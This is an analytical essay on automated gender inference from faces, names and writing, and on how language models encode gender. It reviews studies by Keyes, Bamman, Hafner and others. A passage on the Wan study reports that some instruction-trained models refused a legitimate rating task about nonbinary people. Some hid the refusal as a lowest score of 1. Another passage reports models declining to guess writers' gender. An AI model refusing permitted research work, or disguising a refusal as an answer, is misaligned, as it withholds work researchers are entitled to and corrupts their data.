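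For *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) read 58 papers on recognising gender in photographs. About 95% treated gender as binary, 72% as unchangeable and 60% as a matter of visible anatomy. These three assumptions make up the folk view. Keyes argues that better training data can't fix this, because being trans means knowing one's own gender better than the people who assigned it, so a system that assigns gender without consent can't include trans people.

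Serano could accept that argument as it stands. A follower of Butler would reject its appeal to self-knowledge but could reach the same conclusion, because in Butler's theory there is no inner gender for a camera to detect.

Appearance does provide some evidence of how people describe themselves. In one of the studies that Keyes reviewed, researchers ran a face-reading program on the profile pictures of Twitter users. It returned "female" for 82% of those who described themselves with words like "wife" or "girl", and "male" for 86% of those who used words like "husband" or "dude". The program contradicted roughly one person in six, so the claim that gender can't be read from the outside is right in the sense that a guess can't settle any one person's gender, but it is too strong if it means that such guesses are worthless.

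### Who gets the wrong label

Suppose that 10 people in a group of 1,000 are nonbinary, and that a program with two labels is right about 99% of the others. Its overall accuracy is about 98%, but it mislabels every nonbinary person. Keyes argues that errors that fall disproportionately on one population are discrimination, even if that population is small, and that trans people already face the same mistake in most other places.

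A program with only two labels could still label trans women and trans men correctly, so how often it mislabels them is an empirical question. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) tested this on commercial services. According to the Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Facial recognition technology struggles to see past gender binary*, systems from IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and Clarifai labeled trans men as women 38% of the time.

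*Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, which Keyes co-wrote, makes a similar case about names. It cites a study that compared the output of name-based tools with the self-reported gender and race of nearly 20,000 social science authors. Overall error rates ranged from 4.6% to 86% depending on the tool, and the rate for some groups reached 100%. Another study it cites found that a tool with no data on a name is most accurate if it always labels the person "male", which mislabels everyone who is not a man.

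These findings weaken the earlier defence of name labels, which assumed that errors are random and that researchers know roughly how common they are. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* argues that researchers can learn the error rate only by asking people. A rate measured among mostly American social scientists is a poor guide to the rate among users in India or authors in another century. The paper concludes that nobody should take name-based results about real people seriously unless they have been checked against self-reports.

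That standard is hard for a historian to meet, because they can't ask an author who died in 1910 about their gender. But the paper also accepts research on how people perceive names, and it repeats old advice from the study of names that a name is evidence about the person who gave it, not the person who has it. So the historian could report how many books appeared under names that readers of the time would have taken for women's. That wouldn't show how many women wrote books, but it would be enough to answer some questions about the literary market.

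Gender labels can also harm people long after the original study. In 2012, two NLP researchers published a list of authors in their field with binary gender labels, and later studies reused it. The list misgenders some of those scientists and records names they gave up when they transitioned.

### Whether the task needs a gender

Keyes asks designers whether what they are building has to be gendered, and whether gender is the variable they want. The pizzeria's screen used gender as a stand-in for appetite, when a customer's previous orders would probably have been a better guide. One of Hamidi and colleagues' interviewees suggested that a robot could ask her name and use it when offering her coffee. The robot would not need to know her gender. Larson similarly advises researchers to avoid using gender as a variable unless the research question requires it.

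Some tasks do benefit from gender labels. Hovy's study of Trustpilot reviews found that demographic factors improve classification. A program that translates "my doctor" into Spanish usually has to choose between a masculine and a feminine noun, and an audit for unequal treatment needs some way to group people. Most tasks can plausibly do without the label, but nobody in this debate has counted how many need it.

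The critics also differ about how far to go. Keyes tells designers to avoid implementing automatic gender recognition. Hamidi and colleagues recommend leaving gender out where it is unnecessary, and say they are not necessarily arguing for its elimination.

Even Keyes would let researchers search Twitter profiles for pronouns and for words such as "enby", an informal term for a nonbinary person. This still infers gender from text, but it relies on words people chose to describe themselves. The inference can be wrong, since pronouns alone don't establish a person's gender.

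### From faces to text

Both 2018 studies were mainly about technology that examines bodies, and some of the concerns they describe don't apply to writing. Keyes's most serious scenario is a camera at a bathroom door that alerts a guard, who may then call the police. A program that labels drill reviews can't do that, and it needn't assume that gender is anatomical. Five of the interviewees said that being online gave them more control over how others saw them.

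The arguments about consent and self-knowledge also apply to text, because they don't depend on what kind of evidence the program uses. The arithmetic about two labels applies too. Text may even make the problem of consent worse, because a program can process years of someone's old posts without a camera, and the writer won't see a screen crash that reveals it. If the program ignores the "they" in a writer's profile and infers "female" from the posts, it also takes away the control that those five interviewees valued.

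### Neutral descriptions of people

In systems that describe people, the usual substitute for a gender label is a description of what is visible, such as "a person with short hair" instead of "a man". *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) discusses this strategy for alt text, the written descriptions of images that software reads aloud to blind users. The system infers nothing about identity, so the user decides what the visible features suggest.

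Leaving gender out can deprive some of those users of information they want. In research reported by Microsoft, people who were blind or had low vision wanted different details in different places. On a dating site, for instance, they might want to know a person's perceived gender. In *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) likewise treat the value of such information as dependent on context, and warn that image descriptions could amplify human and AI biases.

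Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, tested whether readers find the substitute neutral. They collected 316 physical attributes, such as "a chiseled jawline". Language models suggested 170, 96 came from six popular novels, and people looking at pictures of faces wrote the other 50. Then 304 American participants rated, from 1 to 7, how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a nonbinary person had a given attribute, for a total of 14,706 ratings. Each participant rated an attribute for only one gender, which kept them from comparing genders directly.

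Participants rated one gender significantly higher than the others on 53% of the attributes, compared with about 5% expected by chance. They agreed with one another most about women and least about nonbinary people, perhaps because they shared no clear picture of how a nonbinary person looks.

The 53% depends partly on which phrases were on the list. The people who wrote the 50 attributes had been asked which features made a face look like a woman's, a man's or a nonbinary person's, so they had a reason to name gendered ones. A high rating for women usually went with a low one for men among those attributes (a correlation of −0.61), but the two ratings tended to rise together among the attributes from novels (0.27). Participants also saw each phrase alone, whereas a real description usually combines several, which could strengthen the impression of gender or cancel it out.

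Wan and colleagues then asked 16 language models the same question. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the human averages most closely, with a correlation of 0.67, and GPT-OSS-20B least closely, with 0.17. The models mostly gave ratings from 3 to 5, so they reproduced the direction of people's associations better than the strength.

Some models declined to answer, and did so far more often when the question was about a nonbinary person. One response was that nonbinary people can have any eye shape, just like anyone else. This is equally true of women and men, and the question was about what people would say. Almost all the refusals came from Gemini 3 Flash and open models trained to follow instructions. The open models rarely refused before that training, so the training probably caused their refusals. Sometimes a model refused by giving the lowest rating, 1, which someone looking only at the numbers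 would mistake for a strong opinion.

### Animals without a gender

In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) studied fiction, where a model can choose a character's gender freely. They asked six models to write up to three sentences continuing a story that began, "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving". They swapped in seven animals and four settings and collected 23,800 stories. Another program identified the pronouns that referred to the animal. Stories that used "it" or "they", or just repeated "the bear", counted as neutral.

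In an earlier survey, 1,327 readers of *The Pudding*, an online magazine, continued nearly the same story, but only with the river setting. The last column shows how often an animal was "he" when the story gave it a gender.

| Writer | Neutral | "He" | "She" | "He" among gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 78% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 99% |
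| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 97% |
| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 95% |
| All six models, river only | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 92% |
| People, river only | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 75% |

Very few of the animals were female. Bears were female in 8 of 3,400 stories, and more than half of all the female animals were cats. The true share may be lower than 2.2%, because in a hand-checked sample, a fifth of the stories the program labelled feminine were not.

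The neutral stories rarely included nonbinary characters either. Nield (2026) reports in *'Virtually Absent'* that 3% of the human answers used "they" for the animal, while only two of the models' stories did.

Finkley and colleagues say that the models were six times less likely than people to create a female character. On the river stories alone, which are the fair comparison, they were nearly five times less likely. The models also wrote fewer male characters than people did, but neutral wording replaced "she" much more often than "he". If it had replaced both at the same rate, about 9% of the models' river animals would have been female, instead of 2.8%.

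Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers encourage neutral wording to avoid bias, and that this wording helps to erase female characters. In *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (UW News, 2026), Walsh calls this a hypothesis because outsiders can't see how companies train their models. The differences between models give it only limited support. Neutral wording can hide a male default, but it doesn't seem to create one. OLMo 3 was by far the most neutral model, yet it had the second-highest share of female characters and a balance between "he" and "she" close to that of the human writers. GPT-5.1 was the least neutral and wrote "he" 36 times as often as "she".

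People also default to "he". The prompt in *The Pudding*'s survey gave the bear no gender, but respondents called it "he" about three times as often as "she". *The Pudding*'s readers are not a representative sample, but Liu and colleagues' study of novels also found a masculine lean.

A model can also have a default gender that doesn't show until someone asks about gender directly. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, showed four models pictures of workers whose faces were hidden. When asked what the worker was doing, three of the models almost always wrote "the person" or otherwise avoided gender. When told to guess the worker's gender, all four answered "male" for at least 88% of the hairdressers, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. One model wrote that flower shops are typically associated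 with women, then answered that the florist was a man.

An image generator made the pictures, so some of the supposedly ambiguous figures may have looked male, although a human checker removed any with visible signs of gender. Three of the four models also departed from the default by guessing "female" for most of the nurses.

### Withholding a gender and being neutral

Both Keyes and Hamidi et al. could accept all these results. They want systems not to assert a gender that is unknown, which doesn't require readers to stop imagining one. A blind user who hears "long hair" and pictures a woman is making their own guess and can drop it on learning more. If the system stored the label "female", every program that later used the label would receive the same guess as a fact.

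This is a good reply on misgendering, but Wan and colleagues are right that gendered description is less visible than a gendered label. Someone can object more easily to being called "she" than to a system that mentions women's waists and men's jawlines. Developers who use neutral wording would still have to check which features their system describes, and they couldn't cite the absence of gendered pronouns as proof that it treats everyone alike.

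The reply doesn't help much with the animal stories. A bear in a story has no gender identity that a model could get wrong, so withholding its gender protects nobody. The models also didn't withhold it consistently, since they gave the animal a gender in 43% of the stories. Finkley and colleagues would prefer models to distribute genders more evenly among their characters, which seems reasonable for fictional animals. That wouldn't help with Andrea's review, because choosing evenly between "male" and "female" would still be guessing.

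## Does writing reveal a stable gender?

A fixed gender label makes the most sense if a writer's gender shows in whatever they write. Someone who accepts the performativity argument would expect the signs of gender to change with the audience, the topic and the kind of text. A classifier should beat chance on either view, so high accuracy doesn't show which is right. In some studies, high accuracy shows very little because the researchers chose labels that were likely to match the writing.

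### Circular labels

In 2010, Delip Rao and colleagues tried to predict the gender of Twitter users from their tweets. According to Larson, they found users whose gender they knew by starting from hygiene products for women or men, and from sororities and fraternities, the women's and men's social clubs at American universities. This gave them about 500 users of each gender.

Larson objects that this is circular, since the researchers used some of people's behaviour on Twitter to decide their gender and then predicted that gender from more of their Twitter behaviour. To see how far circular labels can inflate a score, suppose that 1,000 women and 1,000 men have stated their gender in a survey, and that some of them show a gender cue in their posts.

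| | Feminine cue | Masculine cue | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 300 | 60 | 640 |
| Men | 60 | 300 | 640 |

A researcher who hasn't seen the survey labels the 360 people with a feminine cue "female" and the 360 with a masculine cue "male", and leaves out everyone else. A classifier that looks for the same cues agrees with all 720 labels, so it scores 100%. It matches the survey for 600 of those 720 people, or 83%. For the 1,280 people with neither cue, it can only guess, and will get about 640 right. Its accuracy over all 2,000 people is therefore about 62%.

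Rao and colleagues' study was less circular than this, because following a sorority is not a way of writing. But their method probably still left out many people like the 1,280. *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* warns that people who follow sororities may have an unusually strong gender identity, so results from them may not hold for a more random sample.

Labels based on first names avoid most of this problem, since the name usually isn't in the text given to the classifier. They can still be wrong about individuals, but a classifier can't match them just by reproducing the researcher's interpretation of the posts.

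### Groups that reverse the average

The most thorough study with name labels is *Gender identity and lexical variation in social media*, by Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2012). They collected 9.2 million tweets that 14,464 people in the United States posted in the first half of 2011. To exclude celebrities, companies and spammers, they kept only users who had exchanged messages with between 4 and 100 others, at least two weeks apart. They labelled each user with the gender most common for their first name in American Social Security records. Few names were ambiguous, and half the users had a name that belonged to one gender at least 99.6% of the time.

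A logistic regression classifier trained on the 10,000 most frequent words, including emoticons and punctuation marks, matched the name label for 88.0% of users it had not been trained on, compared with 56% for always answering "male". This is strong evidence of a real pattern, because the labels did not come from the tweets.

Next they listed the 500 words most strongly associated with each gender. More women used emoticons, words for emotions, "lol" and "omg", and stretched spellings such as "yesss". More men used numbers, technology words and swear words. Neither list included "a" or "the", which had counted towards a male author in Koppel and colleagues' British books. That may only be because the test compared how many women and men had used a word at all, and practically everyone uses "the".

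Researchers often sum up such lists by calling women's writing "involved" and men's "informational". Involved language connects the writer with the reader, for example through "I", "you" and contractions. Informational language conveys facts and has more prepositions and longer words. Bamman and colleagues doubt that their own lists support this summary. The names of athletes and teams count as informational, but sports fans use them to bond with one another. Swearing is expressive, yet men did more of it than women.

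They then had a program sort people, half of them women and half men, into twenty groups by vocabulary alone. The program put each person in a random group and calculated every group's average word counts. It then repeatedly moved each person to the group with the closest average and recalculated the averages. Of the 17 groups with at least 100 members, 14 were at least 60% women or at least 60% men. So gender goes with differences in vocabulary even when the program doesn't use gender to form the groups.

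However, several groups reversed the overall pattern. The table gives each kind of word as a share of everything that a group wrote.

| Group, with some typical words | Women in group | Dictionary words | Emoticons and unpronounceable abbreviations | Taboo words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 100% | 74.2% | 4.28% | 0.47% |
| All men | 0% | 74.9% | 2.99% | 0.69% |
| "hubs", "recipe", "fabric" | 90% | 75.6% | 3.27% | 0.14% |
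| "hipster", "totes", "#oscars" | 63% | 77.1% | 1.84% | 0.52% |
| "finna", "wyd", "lmaoo" | 26% | 69.0% | 5.95% | 2.32% |
| "developer", "api", "ios" | 15% | 77.7% | 1.51% | 0.34% |

Women on average used slightly fewer dictionary words than men, but the group with the largest share of women used more than the average man. Its members may have been older, since they used the word "hubs", short for "husband". A mostly male group whose vocabulary included features of African American English used more emoticons and abbreviations than the average woman. The group that tweeted about software was 85% men and swore less than the average woman. These word counts evidently depend on age, race and work as well as gender, and an average for "women" or "men" mixes the effects of all four.

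The overall averages are also very close. The difference in dictionary words is seven in every thousand, which no reader would notice. It is statistically significant only because the sample is so large.

The 17 groups included 1,242 men in mostly female groups and 1,052 women in mostly male groups, together nearly a fifth of everyone. Bamman and colleagues think these people show that there are many ways of being a woman or a man in writing, though a programmer might treat them as errors to reduce. The researchers call the usual method a "house of mirrors" because an analysis that starts by dividing people into women and men can only find evidence for that division.

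This objection is a little too strong. A study that starts with two genders can still find no difference between them, as some have. But it can't show that women write in several distinct ways, or that some writers are neither women nor men, because it averages all the women together and has no category for anyone else. Bamman and colleagues have part of this problem too. Their program formed the groups without using gender, but they described the results with two gender labels taken from a list of names. Larson says their labels are open to some of the same criticism as other researchers', but credits them with explaining their theory of gender and their method.

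### Friends and audiences

Bamman and colleagues also looked at whom people talked to and found that about 63% of connections were between people of the same gender. The more confident the classifier was that a woman's tweets were written by a woman, the more women she tended to have among her contacts (a correlation of 0.38). The same pattern held for men and their male contacts (0.33).

Among the tenth of women whose writing the classifier rated most typical of women, 77% of contacts were women on average, compared with 40% for the tenth rated least typical. Among men, the share of male contacts was 78% for the tenth with the most typically male writing and 49% for the tenth with the least.

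*Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* describes a 16-year-old boy on Twitter who wrote things like "lalaloveya" followed by a heart. Of the 181 people who guessed his gender, 77% thought he was a girl. His account showed that he talked mostly with girls, so he may have picked up their style or adapted to it.

Bamman and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, in which people use language to position themselves in relation to an audience. It fits the performativity argument well, but the correlation could also arise in other ways. A woman who follows ice hockey will mention players and teams, and will probably meet many male fans, without adapting her style to anyone. A few wrong labels would have a similar effect, because a man whose name is usually given to women would appear in the data as a woman with a masculine style and many male friends. Such names were rare in this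 sample, so they probably explain only a small part of the result.

A better test of stability would compare what the same person writes to different people. If gendered style belongs to the writer rather than depending on the audience, it should change little. Neither study made this comparison. Bamman and colleagues combined each person's six months of writing into one set of word counts, and the Dutch researchers acknowledge that they ignored variation within each user.

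### How well people can guess

The Dutch researchers used a game to test how well people can tell a Twitter user's gender from tweets. For each of the 200 users in the game, players saw 20 to 40 tweets with personal names replaced. Annotators had already recorded each user's sex after looking at their tweets, profile and any Facebook or LinkedIn pages. The players made 41,989 guesses, or about 210 per user.

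The players' majority guess was correct for 84% of the users. Individual players who made at least seven guesses averaged 71%. A classifier that the researchers had trained on other Dutch users scored 69%, close to the individual average.

The crowd and the classifier both guessed the wrong gender for the same 21 users. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have overlapped on only about ten users. These users therefore probably write in ways that both people and programs associate with the other sex, and a more sophisticated classifier might not do much better on them.

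Some users' gender was much easier to guess than others'. Of the players who saw a 15-year-old girl's tweets, which were full of hearts and plans with friends, 96% guessed correctly. Only 46% guessed correctly for a 40-year-old woman who had joked about falling flat on her face and about the Dutch cabinet doing the same. The share of players guessing "female" varied across the whole range from user to user, and women and men overlapped considerably. If writing revealed one of two fixed genders, most users should have fallen into two clear groups, with nearly everyone guessing "male" for one and "female" for the other.

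Players tended to disagree more about the gender of older women than of younger ones, which suggests that gender becomes less prominent in women's tweets as they get older. But the researchers compared women of different ages at one time, so the difference could also be generational. About three fifths of the 200 users were under 20. If teenagers display gender more openly than adults, the players might have been less accurate with typical adults.

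### When genre sets the style

In 2006, Susan Herring and John Paolillo studied whether women's and men's blogs differed in involved and informational language. Bamman and colleagues report that Herring and Paolillo found the usual difference at first, but that it disappeared when they compared blogs of the same type. More women wrote diaries, and more men wrote blogs that linked to and commented on other sites.

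Suppose, for example, that diary blogs contain 100 personal pronouns per 1,000 words and link blogs contain 60, regardless of who writes them. If 70% of women's blogs and 30% of men's are diaries and the rest are link blogs, women will average 88 pronouns per 1,000 words and men 72. A classifier could use that gap to predict gender, even though women and men writing the same type of blog would use pronouns at the same rate.

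Larson points out that the blog study's researchers identified bloggers' gender partly from "gender-indexical language", as well as from names and explicit statements. This weakness is another case of circular labelling. But it should have exaggerated the difference between women's and men's writing, so it is unlikely to explain why the difference vanished.

Larson reached a similar result in a 2016 article on 193 legal memoranda by first-year law students in the United States, who had described their own gender in a text box. Larson found no difference between women and men in how involved or informational their memoranda were. *Gender/Genre*, Larson's dissertation on the subject, suggests that a professional genre might have this effect because new students learn its conventions as if they were compulsory and believe that breaking them could damage their careers.

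Georgia Tech announced the article under a title much broader than the result supports, *Actually, Men and Women Don't Communicate Differently, at Least In Writing* (2016). The study covered one genre and one dimension of style. If about half of the texts were by women, a sample of this size would usually detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations but miss one of 0.2. Larson's concern that beliefs about gender differences could reduce confidence in female lawyers is reasonable even if small differences exist.

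Genre doesn't explain every difference. Koppel and colleagues' classifier distinguished women's texts from men's with 77% accuracy, even though they had balanced the texts by sub-genre. It could combine hundreds of small differences that a comparison of a few averages would miss. But what it learned from fiction was of little use on non-fiction, so most of the differences between women's and men's writing don't carry over from one to the other.

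A defender of fixed labels could say that strict conventions hide a writer's gender, and Larson's results don't rule this out. But if so, gender does not show in everything a person writes. The explanation also fits poorly with the bloggers, who were free to write as they liked. Women chose to keep diaries more often than men did, so a blogger's gender may show in what they decide to write and hardly at all in how they write it.

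### Individual style

People's writing is fairly stable in other respects. Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, trained programs to recognise individual Reddit users from about 5,000 words of each user's older comments, then tested them on newer comments. With 16 candidates, accuracy was about 70%, compared with 6% for random guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from people returning to the same topics, but it suggests that many people keep recognisable writing habits.

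Wyss and Overdorf then removed the true author from the candidates, so the program had to choose someone else. It tended to choose a person who shared a demographic characteristic with the author. The gender labels came from tags that users had chosen to display next to their names. The researchers grouped these tags as "woman", "man" and "trans*", but they can't tell whether a given user meant sex or gender.

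This is evidence that groups of writers have something in common, because the program was designed to identify individuals and had no gender labels to learn from. But they may only share subject matter. Many of the users came from forums such as r/askmen and r/asktransgender, and people who discuss transition in several places will use some of the same words. Wyss and Overdorf also note that programs trained to predict traits like gender generally fit their training source too closely, as Koppel and colleagues' classifier did.

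### What recent language models infer

Researchers can now ask a general language model to judge a writer's gender without training it on labelled texts. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a set of 5,592 argumentative essays by American students aged roughly 11 to 18. For each essay, it could answer "male", "female" or "uncertain".

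GPT-4o named a gender for only 8% of the essays on average (4.4% to 13.5%, depending on the topic). When it did, it was right 92% of the time (86% to 96%). Reporting only the 92% would repeat the mistake of the researcher who left out the 1,280 people with no cue. If GPT-4o had guessed at random on the essays it was uncertain about, its overall accuracy would have been about 53%.

That figure probably underestimates what the essays reveal, since "uncertain" may reflect caution learned in training as well as a lack of evidence. How often a model answers is a poor measure of how much it can infer. The same model judged whether students were native English speakers for about 99% of essays, but its accuracy averaged 82%, while always answering "native" would have been right for about 90% of the students.

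GPT-4o named a gender most often for the two topics about extracurricular activities and least often for the one about phones at school. A student arguing about clubs may well mention football or cheerleading. Many of the gender clues could therefore have been in what students said about their lives, although Yang and colleagues attribute the correct answers to distinctive linguistic patterns.

In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) compared language models' guesses from much shorter texts with the writers' self-reported gender. They used 10,000 Twitter posts, averaging 92 characters, by 1,000 people who had answered a survey. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right about the writer's gender for 69% of the posts it answered, while always answering "female" would have been right for 54%. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused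 to guess for most posts.

Pagan and colleagues call this a modest edge, and it closes about a third of the gap between the simple rule and perfect accuracy. That is more than one might expect from a single short post, since the Dutch classifier needed at least 20 tweets to reach the same figure, though the samples differ too much for a strict comparison. The survey panel was mostly middle-aged or older. Every author in it appears as female or male, so the result doesn't show how the model would classify nonbinary people.

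The researchers mainly studied how models choose posts to recommend, and they wanted self-reported gender to avoid circular labels. If gender labels are inferred from people's posts, the same wording may affect both the label and the model's choice of post. A study might then conclude that the model favours men when the model really favours a style labelled male.

Other tests involve no real writers. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* gave ten models childlike, misspelled sentences, such as "My favorit toy is my doll Molly!" and a matching one about a Superman figure, and asked them to imagine the writer and give a name, age and gender. The researchers repeated each of the 40 sentences ten times. They scored a model 0 if it always chose the stereotypical gender and 1 if it always chose the opposite, with a nonbinary writer counting as half.

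All ten models mostly followed the stereotypes, and none averaged above 0.4 for either kind of sentence. Mistral Small 4 scored 0.39 for masculine sentences and 0.16 for feminine ones, so it was more likely to attribute a Superman figure to a girl than a doll to a boy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern, though the difference was no longer significant without the six sentences that stated the writer's gender. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 showed the opposite pattern, and Qwen3.6 attributed every masculine sentence to a boy. The other five models showed no significant difference between the two kinds of sentence.

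These answers can't be right or wrong, because nobody wrote the sentences. The answers show which conventions a model applies, just as the Dutch players' guesses showed which conventions the players applied. A model could score well on real posts by applying the same conventions if enough of the writers follow them.

### From an average to one person

An average difference gives some information about an individual. In the invented example, a feminine cue is five times as common among women as among men. If half the people on a site are women, someone who shows the cue has an 83% chance of being a woman.

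But the odds change with the population. On a forum for tradespeople where one member in ten is a woman, 30 of every 100 women and 54 of every 900 men would show the cue, so a person who shows it would have only a 36% chance of being a woman. Labelling everyone who shows it "female" would be wrong most of the time, even though women are still five times as likely as men to show it. A researcher who moves a classifier from one site to another therefore needs to know the new site's mix of women and men, even if each gender writes the same way on both sites.

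A classifier's accuracy also varies from person to person. Bamman and colleagues' 88% is an average across users. Their classifier may almost always be right about a woman who writes about recipes and her "hubs", but almost always wrong about one who writes mainly about ice hockey. Adding more of the second woman's tweets could increase the classifier's confidence in the wrong label, because her style is stable but differs from the one it has learned to associate with women.

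Her tweets don't make her any less a woman. They also wouldn't give anyone a good reason to doubt her if she stated her gender, since the classifier has learned only what other people with women's names tend to write. Andrea is nonbinary, so a classifier with two labels will be wrong about every one of Andrea's reviews, however much of Andrea's writing it processes.

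## What language models have learned about gender and sex

Even when their training data has no gender labels, language models learn to associate "woman" with some words more than others. Researchers have spent about a decade trying to remove the associations they regard as stereotypes. This requires deciding which associations are stereotypes and which are part of a word's meaning. A follower of Butler would classify some of them differently than most of these researchers do.

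### Separating "woman" from "homemaker"

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers called a vector. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Their embeddings were trained on Google News articles and had 300 numbers per word. A program can complete analogies by subtracting vectors. For example, man − woman ≈ king − queen, so "man" is to "king" as "woman" is to "queen". The same arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

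To remove such links, the researchers took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and combined the differences into a single gender direction, g. They then split each word's vector w into a part that lies along g and a remainder:

w = (w · g)g + w⊥

For words they considered neutral, they deleted the gender part and rescaled the rest to length 1. In a simplified version with two numbers, the first for gender, "nurse" might start at (0.6, 0.8). Deleting the gender part leaves (0, 0.8), which rescales to (0, 1). Another step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" is equally close to both.

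The share of the embedding's top 150 she–he analogies that at least five of ten crowdworkers rated as stereotypes fell from 19% to 6% after the change. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" changed from "nurse" to "physician", and the embedding did about as well as before on standard tests of word meaning.

The method did not change words that the researchers considered gendered by definition. They began with a hand-checked list of 218 such words, which included "uterus", "testosterone", "ovarian cancer" and "prostate cancer" as well as "mother" and "king". The embedding therefore still paired "she" with ovarian cancer and "he" with prostate cancer, and all ten crowdworkers called that pairing appropriate. Bolukbasi and colleagues admit that the choice of words was partly subjective. In their appendix, they say that they treated doubtful words as neutral, and they mention "estrogen"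 as a word with exceptions because men have small amounts of it, but "estrogen" is still on their list of gendered words.

In *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, Franziska Hafner, Ana Valdivia and Luc Rocher object that keeping the pairing of "she" with ovarian cancer implies that nobody with ovaries can be "he". That is too strong, because a vector only places one word closer to another and doesn't rule anything out. But they are right that the pairing isn't true by definition, since having ovaries is a matter of sex and the definition of ovarian cancer doesn't include the patient's pronoun.

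Calado objects more broadly that word-vector methods rely on a "binary thinking" that goes beyond having only two genders and limits how well the methods work. The gender direction, for example, places each word on a line between "he" and "she", so it can represent "nonbinary" only as a mixture of the two.

### How the audit worked

An earlier audit, *Gender Trouble in Word Embeddings*, applied Butler's theory to BERT, which, like RoBERTa, predicts missing words. It found that BERT represents both gender and sex as binary, and represents words associated with maleness more narrowly. It also concluded that a single trained model can't keep up with changing norms, though further training might update it.

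Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher tested 16 models from the GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, Llama and Mistral families. The models range in size from 60.5 million to 70.6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They wrote ten sentence openings, such as "The person who has testosterone is". Five mention a characteristic usually considered male (male, penis, prostate, testosterone, XY chromosomes) and five mention its female counterpart.

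For each opening, they calculated the probability of seven continuations: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit". "Genderqueer" is a broad term for people whose gender doesn't fit the usual two categories, and "two-spirit" is a term that some Indigenous North Americans use. As a baseline, the researchers also calculated the probability of 47 nouns unrelated to people, including "windscreen" and "courthouse".

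A second set of openings, such as "The person who is nonbinary has", measured how likely the models were to continue with each of 110 illnesses, 40 mental and 70 physical.

Many of these probabilities are tiny, so the researchers compared them with log probability ratios:

LPR = ln P(A) − ln P(B)

The ratio is 0 if A and B are equally probable and positive if A is more probable. If a model gives "a woman" a probability of 0.02 after the opening about estrogen and 0.001 after the one about testosterone, the ratio is ln 0.02 − ln 0.001 = ln 20, or about 3.0. If "genderfluid" has a probability of two in a billion after "estrogen" and one in a billion after "testosterone", its ratio is ln 2, or about 0.7. "Genderfluid" is far rarer than "a woman", but this doesn't affect the result because each ratio compares probabilities of the same word.

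### What the models predicted

Every model always gave its highest probability to either "a man" or "a woman". After each of the ten openings, the most probable term in the largest Llama and Mistral models was the one the folk view would predict. In the matched ratios, mentioning a male characteristic usually made "a man" more probable, and mentioning a female one usually made "a woman" more probable. Both effects were more consistent in larger models. The other five terms showed no consistent pattern.

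Some models gave some or all of those five terms less probability than the median unrelated noun. This was true of all five terms in the largest T5 model, and of "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" in Mixtral, the larger Mistral model.

The researchers gave each model a single score for its agreement with the folk view. The smallest T5 model scored 0.42 and Mixtral scored 3.22. Larger models tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between size and score across the 16 models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order by size and by score.

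The illness test compared each gender term with "a man". If "The person who is nonbinary has" raises the probability of mental illnesses more than that of physical ones, the model associates being nonbinary with mental illness in particular. The table gives results for the largest model in each family. The last two columns show where the difference between mental and physical illnesses was statistically significant.

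| Model | Parameters | Openings where the folk view's term came first | Significant for the five trans and nonbinary terms | Significant for "a woman" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | Most | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | Most | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| T5 3B | 2.85 billion | Most | 3 of 5 | No |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7 billion | All 10 | 5 of 5 | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.6 billion | All 10 | 2 of 5 | No |

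*Gender Trouble in Language Models* slightly overstates the association with mental illness by calling it consistent. The smaller RoBERTa model showed no significant difference for any term. The association doesn't clearly grow with model size either, since the 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed it for more terms than the 70-billion-parameter one.

Some of the associations with individual illnesses are odd. For example, body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with imagined or minor flaws in one's appearance, was often among the three illnesses most associated with a trans or nonbinary term. This may be partly because people often confuse the term in writing with gender dysphoria, the current name for a diagnosis that some trans people receive.

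Hafner (2025), in *Do language models have an issue with gender?*, mentions that GPT-2 is more likely to associate "coronavirus" with a man than with a genderqueer person. But GPT-2's training text ends in 2017, before the pandemic, so the model had probably seen few sentences about ordinary people with a coronavirus. The comparison between 40 mental and 70 physical illnesses is better evidence than the result for any single illness.

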